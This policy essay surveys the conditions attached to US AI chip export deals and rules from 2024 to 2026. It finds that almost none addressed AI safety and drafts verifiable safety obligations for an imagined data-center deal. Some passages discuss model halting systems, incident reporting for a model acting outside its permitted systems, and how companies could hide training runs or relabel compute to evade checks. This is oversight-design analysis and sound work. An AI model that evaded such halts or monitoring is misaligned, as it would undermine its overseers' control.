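Between 2024 and 2026 the United States attached conditions to a series of AI chip deals, but hardly any of the conditions concerned what AI models might do. American officials asked for guards, customer lists, investment in the United States and a share of the revenue. They changed the terms so often that several sets never took effect. Nearly all these deals involve the United States because American companies design most of the leading AI chips and the US government licenses their export.

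The demands fall into four groups. Security conditions protect chips and model weights from theft or tampering. Diversion controls keep chips and their use away from forbidden countries, customers and purposes. Investment conditions bring the grantor money, factories or other economic benefits. AI safety conditions require testing a model for dangerous abilities, restraining what it does, or keeping it under human control. Protecting weights from theft, which the imagined data-center company must also do, counts here as security rather than safety.

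### Microsoft's deal with G42

According to Varma's *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*, Microsoft said in 2024 that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. G42's business ties to China had worried American officials. In return for the investment and a close partnership with Microsoft, G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems. It also signed a binding assurance agreement with Microsoft, which the two companies drew up in consultation with the US and UAE governments.

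Microsoft described the agreement as a commitment to follow laws and regulations on trade, security, business integrity and responsible AI. The responsible AI part is loosely a safety condition, but it required little because neither the United States nor the UAE had much binding law on the subject in 2024.

The agreement also made Microsoft, a private company, partly responsible for holding G42 to its commitments. Microsoft was well placed to notice a breach because it would be working with G42, but its $1.5 billion investment also depended on G42's success. A government that relies on such an arrangement should probably require the investor to report problems to it directly.

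### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration tried to replace bargains of this kind with a worldwide system. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, required a license to export advanced AI chips to any country, with exceptions by tier. Companies from the United States and 18 allies could generally buy the chips without a license once they had certified a few promises about resale and rental. China and other countries under American arms embargoes remained barred from buying them, and every other country could buy a limited number.

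The ration through 2027 was 790 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, the standard AI chip of the time. Washington could double the ration for a government that gave satisfactory assurances about protecting the chips.

A data-center company could get around the ration by becoming a validated end user, which required it to pass the bureau's vetting and accept a list of terms. Its own government also needed an arrangement with Washington. The company could then install the equivalent of roughly 100,000 H100s in a country by the end of 2025 and 320,000 by 2027. If the imagined company's 100,000 chips were H100s, they would have used up its country's entire ration, even after a doubling, but less than a third of the company's 2027 allowance as a validated end user.

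Six of the bureau's 19 numbered terms mainly concerned security. A data center had to meet the strictest level of FedRAMP, the federal standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either a roving guard patrol at all hours or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. If someone could extract a model's weights through a connection within six months, the company had to restrict that connection to a narrow, well-defined interface.

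Another ten terms controlled where chips went, who used them and for what. The company had to count its chips for the bureau every February and August, cut its dependence on advanced Chinese chips, and refuse to support foreign militaries the bureau named. American companies with the widest form of validation had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States. The remaining three covered records, certification and penalties, and the bureau didn't ask for investment.

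It didn't require anyone to test a model either, or to plan for what to do if a model proved dangerous. The closest term was the ninth, which prohibited using the chips for weapons of mass destruction, censorship or unlawful surveillance. That term restricts what customers do with computing power, and a company could obey it without knowing anything about how its models behave.

The omission is odd because safety was one of the bureau's stated reasons for the rule. It argued that spreading AI in stages would allow time to understand each generation's risks and develop safety measures before the most advanced models spread worldwide. But the rule pursued this aim only by limiting where advanced models could be trained and sent. A validated company needed permission to train a closed model outside the allied countries if training took more than 10²⁶ operations, the scale the bureau expected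 of the next generation. Exporters also generally needed a license to send the weights of such a model beyond trusted companies and countries. A developer in an allied country could train the same model without any safety testing and still comply.

Exporters had until May 15, 2025 to comply, and that month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The 19 terms are still a useful drafting model, but they don't show whether companies would have met them or whether the bureau would have revoked a large customer's status for violating them.

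### The Gulf approvals of 2025

The new administration preferred individual deals. It reached an AI agreement with the UAE in May 2025. Bloomberg's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales for US Projects in UAE* (2025) reports that by October the bureau had licensed several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for projects there by Oracle and other American customers. In November, the administration allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, then Nvidia's most advanced processors.

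The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the export approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". This probably means that the companies must guard the chips and report where they are and who uses them, though the wording could also cover model testing.

Both countries had also agreed to invest in the United States. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) puts the Emirati pledge at about $1.4 trillion over ten years, alongside security terms that included removing equipment made by the Chinese technology company Huawei. The pledge would average $140 billion a year, roughly a quarter of the UAE's annual economic output, so the figure deserves some suspicion. The UAE had also announced it in March 2025, two months before the AI agreement, and Emirati state funds were already large investors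 in America. Chip access may therefore account for only a small part of the investment.

Investment pledges can also weaken the other conditions. If G42 broke a security rule, American officials might still stop chip exports, but they would have a reason not to because the company's home country would be financing American data centers.

### H200 chips for China

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a chip one step below its best, to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 percent. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the offer into effect on January 15. The bureau, which had until then presumed it would refuse licenses for such sales, would now consider each application for the H200, AMD's MI325X and weaker chips on its merits, provided the exporter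 could certify that a list of conditions was met.

Several of the conditions protect American buyers. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. The exports also may not delay American orders or use up factory capacity that would otherwise serve them. The Chinese buyer must secure the building that holds the chips, screen its customers and keep the chips from military use. The exporter must list any remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

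The exporter also needs an independent American laboratory to test a sample from every shipment. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) describes this as a check on performance and security. The lab examines processing speed, memory and other specifications to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the license allows. This isn't AI safety testing, because the lab doesn't examine any AI model.

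The testing requirement also helps the government collect its 25 percent. The new policy covers only exports from the United States, but most of these chips are made in Taiwan, so a seller has to import them, have them tested and then export them. The chips are subject to a 25 percent tariff on entry, which Trump announced the day before the rule took effect. Pillsbury, a law firm, notes that the tariff covers only chips within narrow technical limits and exempts nearly every domestic use, so in practice it seems to fall on chips bound for China. An import tariff also avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports, which was a problem for the earlier 15 percent arrangement.

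Hardly any of the H200 chips that Washington cleared for sale to China had arrived by September 2026. By then, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, had clearance to buy up to 75,000 each, or about 750,000 in all. In July an American trade official said very few had shipped, and in September Chinese customs was still blocking them.

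The United States caused part of the delay. In March, Alper and Nellis reported for Reuters that US security requirements were holding up shipments and might persuade China not to buy. But by autumn the main obstacle was the Chinese government. Threatening to withhold the next batch of chips puts no pressure on a buyer whose own government has already refused it.

The Fudan analysis cites a critic, Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, who argued that the bureau would struggle to verify where the chips went and that even conditional sales could greatly increase China's computing power. So few chips have been delivered that the conditions have not really been tested.

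### The draft rule that tied chips to investment

In late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft to replace the Diffusion Rule. It would have applied almost everywhere, including to close allies, and its demands rose with the size of the installation. Alper and Nellis, who reported on a document describing the draft, give these tiers:

| Size of installation | What the draft would have required |
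|---|---|
| Under 1,000 chips | Possibly a license, unless the exporter monitored the chips and the recipient used software to keep them from joining a larger cluster |
| Up to 100,000 | Assurances from the buyer's government |
| Up to 200,000 | Possibly visits by American export officials as well |
| 200,000 or more | Investment in American AI data centers, or security guarantees |

The imagined company, with 100,000 chips, would have needed assurances from its government but would not have had to invest in the United States. Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s, might have faced the top tier.

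Accounts differ on what the top tier required. Alper and Nellis describe investment or security guarantees, while the Fudan analysis says a buyer would have needed both. If either was enough, a rich country could have avoided the security terms by investing, even for the largest installations, where theft or diversion would do the most harm.

Saif Khan, a former Biden administration official, told Reuters that the rule could help stop diversion and make the biggest AI supercomputers more secure. But he objected to requiring licenses worldwide, which he said suggested that the administration wanted bargaining power over allies more than security. The Commerce Department's response partly supported this reading, since the department spoke of formalizing the approach it had taken with Saudi Arabia and the UAE, which had both agreed to invest.

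The department withdrew the draft on March 13, eight days after the Reuters report. Freifeld of Reuters reported that an official said it had only ever been a draft, and that a former official attributed the withdrawal to disagreement inside the administration about how to combine global AI supremacy with national security. Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reported that the official notice gave no further explanation. The draft did not cover model weights, which the Diffusion Rule had controlled.

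### The American AI Exports Program

Three days later, the Commerce Department opened a new phase of a program that promotes AI exports. From April 1, groups of American companies could propose packages of chips, data storage, models, cybersecurity and applications, and the government would support the sale of those it selected to foreign buyers. The Fudan analysis describes this as a change of method, in which Washington influences how other countries build AI by choosing the suppliers, without having to review every project.

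The program makes buying easier, and possibly financing cheaper, for foreign buyers who take an American-led package. Many are wary of the dependence this would bring. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) reports that delegates from more than 100 countries adopted a declaration in February 2026 seeking "complete independence" from foreign technology platforms. CNAS recommends offering buyers stronger control over their data, a role for local companies, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt.

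It adds that the program should promote only open-weight models that have passed rigorous evaluations for dangerous capabilities. This would be a safety condition, and easy to administer because the government already chooses which packages to support. It would also apply to American exporters, whom officials can question and inspect at home. But this is a think tank's suggestion, and the program's terms do not include it.

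### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A Chinese company can use AI chips without owning them by renting computing over the internet from a data center in, say, Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the new rule is meant to align controls on this kind of access with controls on shipping the chips. The announcement also says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, which is unusual because the bureau has to apply it.

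The rule took effect on November 19. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license if they know chips will go to a data center providing more than 12 million units of processing performance (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or another embargoed country. Linked data centers count as one, and the rule also applies if a center takes on such customers after the chips arrive. If the imagined company's chips were H100s, renting 0.8 percent of its full order to Chinese customers would bring it under the rule. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license.

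The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The commerce secretary judged that these countries posed a higher-than-normal risk of diversion (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American-based companies are exempt if the exporters file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion could face restrictions on what they sell to the United States. Washington is thus prepared to use trade penalties to stop diversion, which it has not done for AI safety.

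The same rule formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule, 18 months after the administration had stopped enforcing it. In the meantime, exporters were unsure which duties still applied. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) had to explain that they still needed licenses for chips going to China-based companies in other countries, because that requirement predated the Diffusion Rule. The November rule kept American jurisdiction over foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, wherever they go, but abolished the control on model weights, the part of the Diffusion Rule that dealt most directly with AI models.

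### Tariff relief in return for factories and chip purchases

The United States has also eased tariffs in return for investment in chipmaking. Under a January 2026 agreement, a Taiwanese company that builds a chip factory in the United States can import up to 2.5 times the factory's planned capacity without paying the semiconductor tariff. The limit falls to 1.5 times its capacity once the factory is finished.

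This resembles a multiplier in a defense offset, except that a company earns more for a planned plant than for a finished one. A company could therefore gain by announcing a large factory and building it slowly, unless officials check its progress. The Commerce Department has recommended a broader scheme, which it calls a tariff offset program, for companies that invest in American chip production.

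The August 2025 tariff deal between the United States and the European Union also covered chips. The United States capped its tariffs on most European goods at 15 percent. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security requirements to keep the technology from leaking to countries of concern. Washington said it would try to make the exports easier once those requirements were in place. The purchase target was a weak commitment, because private companies buy many of the chips in Europe and the EU can't order them to choose American ones.

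### How many conditions concerned AI safety

The table sorts the main conditions. The economic column includes payments and promises to put American customers first.

| Deal or rule | Security | Investment and other economic terms | Diversion control | AI safety proper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, 2024 | Follow security rules | None for G42 | Follow trade rules, remove Chinese equipment | Follow rules on responsible AI |
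| Diffusion Rule's data-center terms, 2025 | 6 of 19 terms | None | 10 of 19 terms | None |
| Gulf approvals, 2025 | Security requirements | Investment in the United States | Reporting, removal of Huawei equipment | None announced |
| EU tariff deal, 2025 | Technology security requirements | $40 billion of chip purchases | Prevent leaks to countries of concern | None |
| H200 rule, 2026 | Secure the building | 25% tariff, volume cap, American orders first | Chip tests, customer screening, no military use | None |
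| Taiwan tariff deal, 2026 | None | Chip factories in the United States | None | None |
| Withdrawn draft, 2026 | Security guarantees | Investment in American data centers | Monitoring, government assurances, site visits | None |
| AI Exports Program, 2026 | Cybersecurity in each package | American-led suppliers | None specific to the program | None |
| November 2026 rule | None | None | Licenses, customer checks, monthly reports | None |

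G42's general promise about responsible AI is the only condition that deals with AI safety itself. Under a broader definition, the Diffusion Rule's protections for model weights would also count, though no data center ever had to comply with them. Those protections relate to safety because a thief who has the weights can remove a model's safeguards.

AI deals have included almost no safety conditions, probably for two main reasons. Export officials have long experience of asking where a product is and who is using it, but much less of judging whether a model is dangerous. And for most of this period, federal law placed no general duty on American developers to test their models, so a foreign company could fairly have asked why it should do more than they did. Washington still had enough leverage from chips to get building standards, customer lists and investment pledges from foreign companies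 and governments, so the lack of safety conditions reflects officials' priorities more than the limits of their leverage.

### Leverage used against safety rules

The United States has also used conditional access to weaken AI rules and safeguards through trade, federal funding and military contracts.

In trade deals, governments apply pressure through clauses on digital business. In its October 2025 agreement with the United States, Malaysia accepted a 19 percent tariff on most of its exports, with exemptions for some goods, and promised not to make American companies hand over technology or source code as a condition of doing business there. Such clauses protect trade secrets, but they could hinder a regulator that wanted to inspect an AI system's code before allowing it on the market. They would interfere much less with testing a model from outside by giving it tasks and studying its answers.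 A country that wants to be able to inspect code should ask for an explicit exception for safety regulators.

Malaysia's concessions also failed to guarantee it lasting access to chips. Thirteen months later, the November rule required new licenses for five countries, including Malaysia.

Within the United States, federal politicians have tried to use broadband funding to discourage states from regulating AI. In 2025, Republican senators proposed giving states a share of $500 million in new broadband funding only if they suspended their AI regulations. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of an existing $42 billion broadband program. The order applied to the money left over after states had paid to build their networks, an amount officials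 had estimated at about $21 billion.

The administration argues that 50 sets of state rules would slow American companies down, and some state laws may well be clumsy. But the states had some of the few binding American rules on frontier AI. California, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. A condition like this makes a state choose between such a law and money for rural internet access, which have little to do with each other.

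The military case was a dispute over the limits Anthropic set on the use of its models. The company had a contract with the US defense department worth up to $200 million. In early 2026 the department demanded the right to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply-chain risk, a label that threatened its business with other military contractors. Anthropic went to court, where some early rulings favored the company and others favored the government.

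The department had a serious argument that elected officials and the law, not the company that sells a tool, should decide how the armed forces use it. It could have acted on that view by ending the contract and buying from someone else. Anthropic's rival OpenAI announced an agreement with the department that same night, so the government didn't need to force Anthropic to change its mind.

The contract gave the department little leverage, since Anthropic's annualized revenue was then about $14 billion. The supply-chain label threatened far more of the company's business, and Anthropic still refused. But other developers will have noticed the penalty for refusing, and a company with fewer customers might have given in. The case also makes it harder for Washington to ask foreign companies for safety restrictions, because they have seen the US government penalize an American company for keeping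 some.

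## Writing a safety obligation that can be judged kept or broken

When G42 promised to follow rules on responsible AI, hardly any such rules existed, so nobody could have shown that it had broken the promise. A condition is usable only if two officials who distrust each other can look at the same evidence and agree on whether the recipient complied. Four tests help in writing such a condition.

An outsider should be able to check whether the recipient has met the obligation without taking its word for it. Meeting the obligation should also depend on the recipient's own actions. A data-center company decides whether to lock its server rooms, but not whether a foreign intelligence service tries to break in. The obligation should be additional, meaning the recipient would not have done the work anyway. The work should also be hard to undo, so that the company can't easily drop it once the last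 chips arrive.

### Six candidate duties

| Duty | Can an outsider observe it? | Is it the recipient's own doing? | Is it additional? | Is it costly to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure model weights | The controls, yes; a quiet theft, no | The controls, yes; the absence of theft, only partly | Partly, since the company wants to protect its own property | Partly: walls stay, but access rules can change in an afternoon |
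| Report large training runs | The reports, yes; omissions, only with chip records | Yes | Usually | No |
| Admit outside testers before release | Yes | Yes, if testers are available | Often | No |
| Report incidents | Only the incidents it reports | The reporting, yes | Depends on local law | No |
| Follow a published safety framework | Partly | Yes, and so is rewriting it | Rarely | No |
| Keep the ability to halt a model | Yes, in a drill | Yes | Partly | Partly, once engineers have built it into the system |

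No duty passes every test. A grantor can still use a duty that is easy to undo, such as monthly reporting, but should expect to get most of its value while it still has chips to withhold.

A promise to secure model weights means little unless it specifies which attackers the security must stop. In May 2025 Anthropic changed its safety policy so that its current security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Previously, the only insiders the standard had excluded were the most skilled ones working for a state. The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that so few employees could steal a model that they barely affected the risk. That may be right, but a grantor that had asked only for "the company's security standard" would have lost its protection against these insiders without having any say. For the imagined company, the most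 likely thief may be the government that owns part of it. The company can't credibly promise to keep that government from stealing the weights, but it can promise to let foreign assessors look for weaknesses in its security.

Reporting training runs is probably additional, since developers normally keep their computing figures secret from competitors. Outside testing is easy to observe in one sense, because either the testers got in or they didn't. What they are free to report is another matter. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the outside evaluator METR examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic gave it extensive access but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and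 whether its findings depended on them. A grantor should insist on at least that much, and preferably on reading the full report itself. (Even a tester with full access can miss a dangerous ability.)

Whether a developer has kept a duty to report incidents depends almost entirely on how "incident" is defined. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a thief copied the weights, the developer would have nothing to report under that heading until someone was hurt, possibly years later and in another country.

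The ability to halt a model is the easiest of the six to test. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The model's output also stops if the central system goes down. An inspector could check a claim like that by timing the shutdown. But the 35 seconds start when someone decides to intervene, so the figure doesn't include the time taken to notice a problem.

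### Inputs, procedures and outcomes

A grantor can reward inputs (such as staff and spending), procedures (such as running a test), or outcomes (such as a year without a theft).

Inputs are easy to count, and the usual way to evade an input requirement is relabeling. If the imagined company gives 80 network engineers on $150,000 a year new titles in AI security, it has met $12 million of a $60 million spending duty without changing anything. Computing can be relabeled too. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies log every job on their chips and disclose the share of computing used to make models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent when a company slows down. A company under pressure could keep doing the same research and log it as something else. Dean and Larsen accept that their basic method isn't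 robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent.

A recipient can follow a required procedure without serving its purpose, by choosing an easy test, running it badly, or running it after deciding to release the model. A test can also be poor without bad faith. Reviewing its first year under its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. It judged the resulting risk to be low. But those evaluations would have fully satisfied a contract that said only "the company shall evaluate each model". Written safety arguments have a similar weakness. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a developer continues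 any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. An official can easily check that the document exists, but needs considerable expertise to judge its argument.

The grantor cares about outcomes, but judging the obligation by them tempts the recipient to hide bad news. A company that would lose 25,000 chips, worth $625 million, for reporting a theft has a strong incentive to call it a network fault. Serious incidents are also rare enough that a careless company will usually get through four years without one.

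Drills avoid some of these problems. An assessor who tries to steal a dummy set of weights, or orders a halt without warning, gets an outcome on schedule that the company can't easily conceal. A company could still evade the obligation by preparing only for the drill, so the assessor should choose the date and vary the method. I expect a contract to work better if it relies mainly on drills and procedures rather than spending, and uses outcomes only to trigger reports.

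### When a threshold stops measuring danger

Safety rules rarely apply to every model, so their drafters have to specify which ones they cover. The usual proxy for danger is the amount of computing used in training. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by the developer. This measure is appealing because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do.

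The proxy worked as long as dangerous abilities required enormous training runs. On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models it had released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms and warned that the threshold alone could miss capable models. Anthropic had called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that the strongest models may still be above 10²⁶.

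In the imagined deal, the first 25,000 chips would need about 116 days to perform 10²⁶ operations if they were Nvidia H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed. With a threshold of 10²⁶, the company could train a model on them for 100 days without having to report it to the grantor. With a threshold of 10²⁵, it would have to report any run that would last longer than about 12 days on all 25,000 chips.

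Lowering the computing threshold only delays the point at which it becomes outdated. If better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, a threshold ten times lower would be as outdated in about two years, halfway through the deal, as the old one is now.

Other proxies also have gaps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but notes that the measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer bound only by a limit on loss could comply while putting its effort into reinforcement learning.

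A contract should therefore state the purpose of a threshold next to the number, add a second trigger based on what a model can do, and set a date for revising both. SB 53 has a weaker provision for revision. From January 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but the recommendations don't change the law by themselves.

### Promises a company can rewrite

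A grantor can avoid drafting its own safety rules by requiring the recipient to follow the framework it has already published. The company knows its systems better than any official does, and can hardly complain that its own rules are unreasonable. SB 53 takes this approach. It requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version, the bill prescribed no particular standards for these plans. A developer may also change its framework, provided it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore lets the state punish a company for breaking its current promises or lying about them, but does little to stop the company from weakening them.

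Anthropic's policy shows how much a framework can change. Until February 2026, the company presented it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*, 2025). Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the implied promise to pause. It also moved a demanding security standard, meant to stop theft by hostile states, from the company's commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy already had a clause that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them.

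If the imagined company had used this framework, and its deal had required it only to follow "its published safety framework", it would have complied fully on both February 23 and February 24. The grantor would have lost a promise of future security overnight without any breach of the deal.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one developer stopped while the rest continued, the least careful companies would set the pace. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version but came to view it more favorably, partly because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise nobody will keep. They also stress that Anthropic kept its existing protections and added public risk reports. I find this fairly persuasive as a defense of the company, but it doesn't help a grantor who has handed over chips in return for the earlier text.

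A company can also control when a duty begins. Under its old policy, Anthropic had to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks once a model could do the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On February 10, 2026, the company decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that point, but acknowledged that ruling it out was getting harder and more subjective. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, in version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one and dropped the promise of a written case. Williams and Freund report Anthropic's own argument that the old system gave it an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because that would trigger expensive safeguards or even a pause.

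Smaller revisions can matter too. Anthropic once finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and the next version of its policy extended the interval to six months. The company sensibly wanted to avoid rushed testing, but a recipient that misses a deadline in a chip deal shouldn't be able to double the time allowed. Anthropic released four more versions after version 3.0 by July 2026, and some tightened the policy. One gave the trust that helps oversee Anthropic the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

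The remedy is to attach a dated copy of the relevant pages to the agreement and to count later changes only if the grantor accepts them in writing. The agreement must also name the right document. Anthropic's compliance framework for its legal duties covers cyberattacks, but its separate voluntary policy dropped its references to cyber operations in version 3.0, according to Williams and Freund. A condition that mentioned only "the company's safety framework" could refer to either document.

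### What aircraft production got right

A few arms buyers have gained lasting abilities from foreign sellers, and their contracts did well on most of the four tests. In 1991 South Korea ordered 120 F-16 fighters. The American factory built 12, Korean workers assembled 36 from kits, and Samsung Aerospace built the remaining 72 under license. Anyone could see whether a finished jet had left the Korean factory. The work was directly related to the purchase, and Samsung would not have built F-16s without the deal. Once several thousand people had learned the job, the seller couldn't take the knowledge back.

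The offsets for the same purchase included American help in designing a training jet, the T-50. It first flew in 2002, and South Korea has since exported versions of it to several countries.

Japan had started earlier, with Mitsubishi building American fighters under license, from the F-86 in the 1950s to the F-15. Flamm considers licensed and joint production much more important than most offsets in spreading technology, and finds it hard to avoid concluding that military programs helped Japan's aerospace industry. Mitsubishi now makes wings for Boeing's 787 airliner.

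The wording got the factories built, but the buyers' competence probably did more to move them from assembly to design. Korean Air had already produced F-5 fighters under license in the 1980s, and the South Korean government paid about 70 percent of the T-50's development costs. When Washington refused in 2015 to release several technologies for South Korea's next fighter, the KF-21, Korean engineers developed their own, and the jet flew in 2022. India also demanded technology through offsets but obtained very little.

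Skeptics have a good case too. At the meeting on aerospace offsets where Flamm spoke, the economist David Mowery was more doubtful that military technology had done much for commercial aviation. Frank Parker of the arms company ITT said there that firms do everything they can to limit what they transfer, and that most of what they sell abroad is mature and sometimes nearly obsolete. Mitsubishi's later record gives the skeptics some support. It spent years developing its own regional jet and gave up in 2023 before the jet was certified.

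The programs may also have succeeded because the seller's side wanted them to. Flamm says the United States deliberately passed technology cheaply to its allies during the Cold War. In his example, a company licenses technology to Japan for $800 million after taxpayers have spent $4 billion on it. The company can still profit because it didn't pay for the research. If so, a well-drafted clause recorded a transfer that both governments already favored, and would have achieved much less against a seller determined to hold back.

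Both accounts suggest that a grantor should require the recipient's own staff to do the safety work. If foreign contractors run the imagined company's security for four years and then leave, the company will have kept every promise, but its staff will have learned almost nothing.

### Five obligations for the imagined deal

Suppose the imagined company puts all 100,000 chips in one data center in its home country. It trains its own models on half of them and rents out the rest. The grantor licenses each batch at the start of the year. Of the $60 million a year in safety costs, $30 million goes to protecting weights, $12 million to outside testing, $8 million to the halting system, $6 million to training records and $4 million to incident reporting.

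The drafts below apply to "covered models". A model is covered if the company trains or stores it on licensed chips and it either took more than 10²⁵ operations to train or showed a dangerous ability listed in the agreement when an outside tester examined it. Annex A lists assessors and testers whom both sides accept.

| Duty | Weak wording | Strong wording |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The company will take appropriate measures, in line with best practice, to protect model weights. | The company shall store covered weights so that no one person can copy them. Twice a year, an assessor from Annex A shall try to steal a dummy set with the help of an employee who has ordinary access. The company shall close every successful route within 60 days. |
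| Training runs | The company will report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. | The company shall report any run that will take a model past 10²⁵ operations 30 days before it starts, counting all training that contributes to that model. Each month it shall send the grantor a log that accounts for 98 percent of available chip-hours. |
| Outside testing | The company will work with outside experts before release where practicable. | At least 30 days before anyone outside the development team uses a covered model that the company has trained, two testers from Annex A shall receive the same access as the company's safety staff. They shall send the grantor their full report and may disclose whether the company has redacted the public version. |
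| Incidents | The company will promptly report serious safety incidents. | The company shall report within 72 hours any unauthorized access to covered weights, any action by a model outside its permitted systems and any failed halt, whether or not anyone came to harm. A named director shall sign a return every month, even if nothing has happened. |
| Halting | The company will maintain the ability to shut down its models if necessary. | Within 60 seconds of an order, the company's own staff shall stop all output from any model on licensed chips. They shall demonstrate this in four drills a year, on dates the grantor chooses. Output shall also stop if the halting system fails. |

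Many real agreements read like the weak versions. They aren't dishonest, though words such as "appropriate", "practicable" and "serious" leave the judgment to the company. The weak training clause does contain a number, but half the first batch would need nearly eight months to reach it.

The 98 percent in the strong version is a compromise, because chips break and records have gaps. Once all the chips have arrived, the unexplained 2 percent could be 2,000 chips, which would need about five months to reach 10²⁵ operations at the speed assumed earlier. A hidden run of that size is possible, but it would have to stay within the unexplained 2 percent every month.

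The testing clause applies before internal use because a model can cause harm inside the company that built it. The clause excludes customers' models because the company may have no right to give testers access to them. The company can still protect any weights that customers store with it and cut off their computing, but it will have to write the halting drills into its rental contracts, and some customers will want a discount.

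Under the incident clause, a company should be in breach only if it fails to report an incident, and reporting one should carry no penalty. Otherwise the company will learn to stay quiet.

One vague sentence, such as a general duty to act in good faith, may still be worth including, because no list covers every danger that might appear in four years. But the grantor shouldn't make a batch of chips depend on that sentence.

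The strong wording also needs to set duties for the grantor. If the grantor withholds approval of every proposed tester, or orders a halting drill during a power cut, the company will fail through no fault of its own. The agreement could give the grantor 14 days to object to a tester, with reasons, and treat silence as consent.

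## Counting performance without inflating it

After the first chips arrive, an official has to decide each year how much of its obligation the recipient has performed. Most arms buyers do this by adding up credits, and the total can be much larger than the value of the work that earned them.

### From a claim to a credit

Suppose an arms seller owes $100 million of offsets. It proposes projects that fit the buyer's rules, carries them out and files a claim with evidence such as invoices and shipping papers. An official checks whether each transaction took place, whether the local partner qualifies and how much of the value is eligible. If the seller bought $40 million of parts from a local factory that had imported $16 million of components for them, a strict official would count only the $24 million of value added locally.

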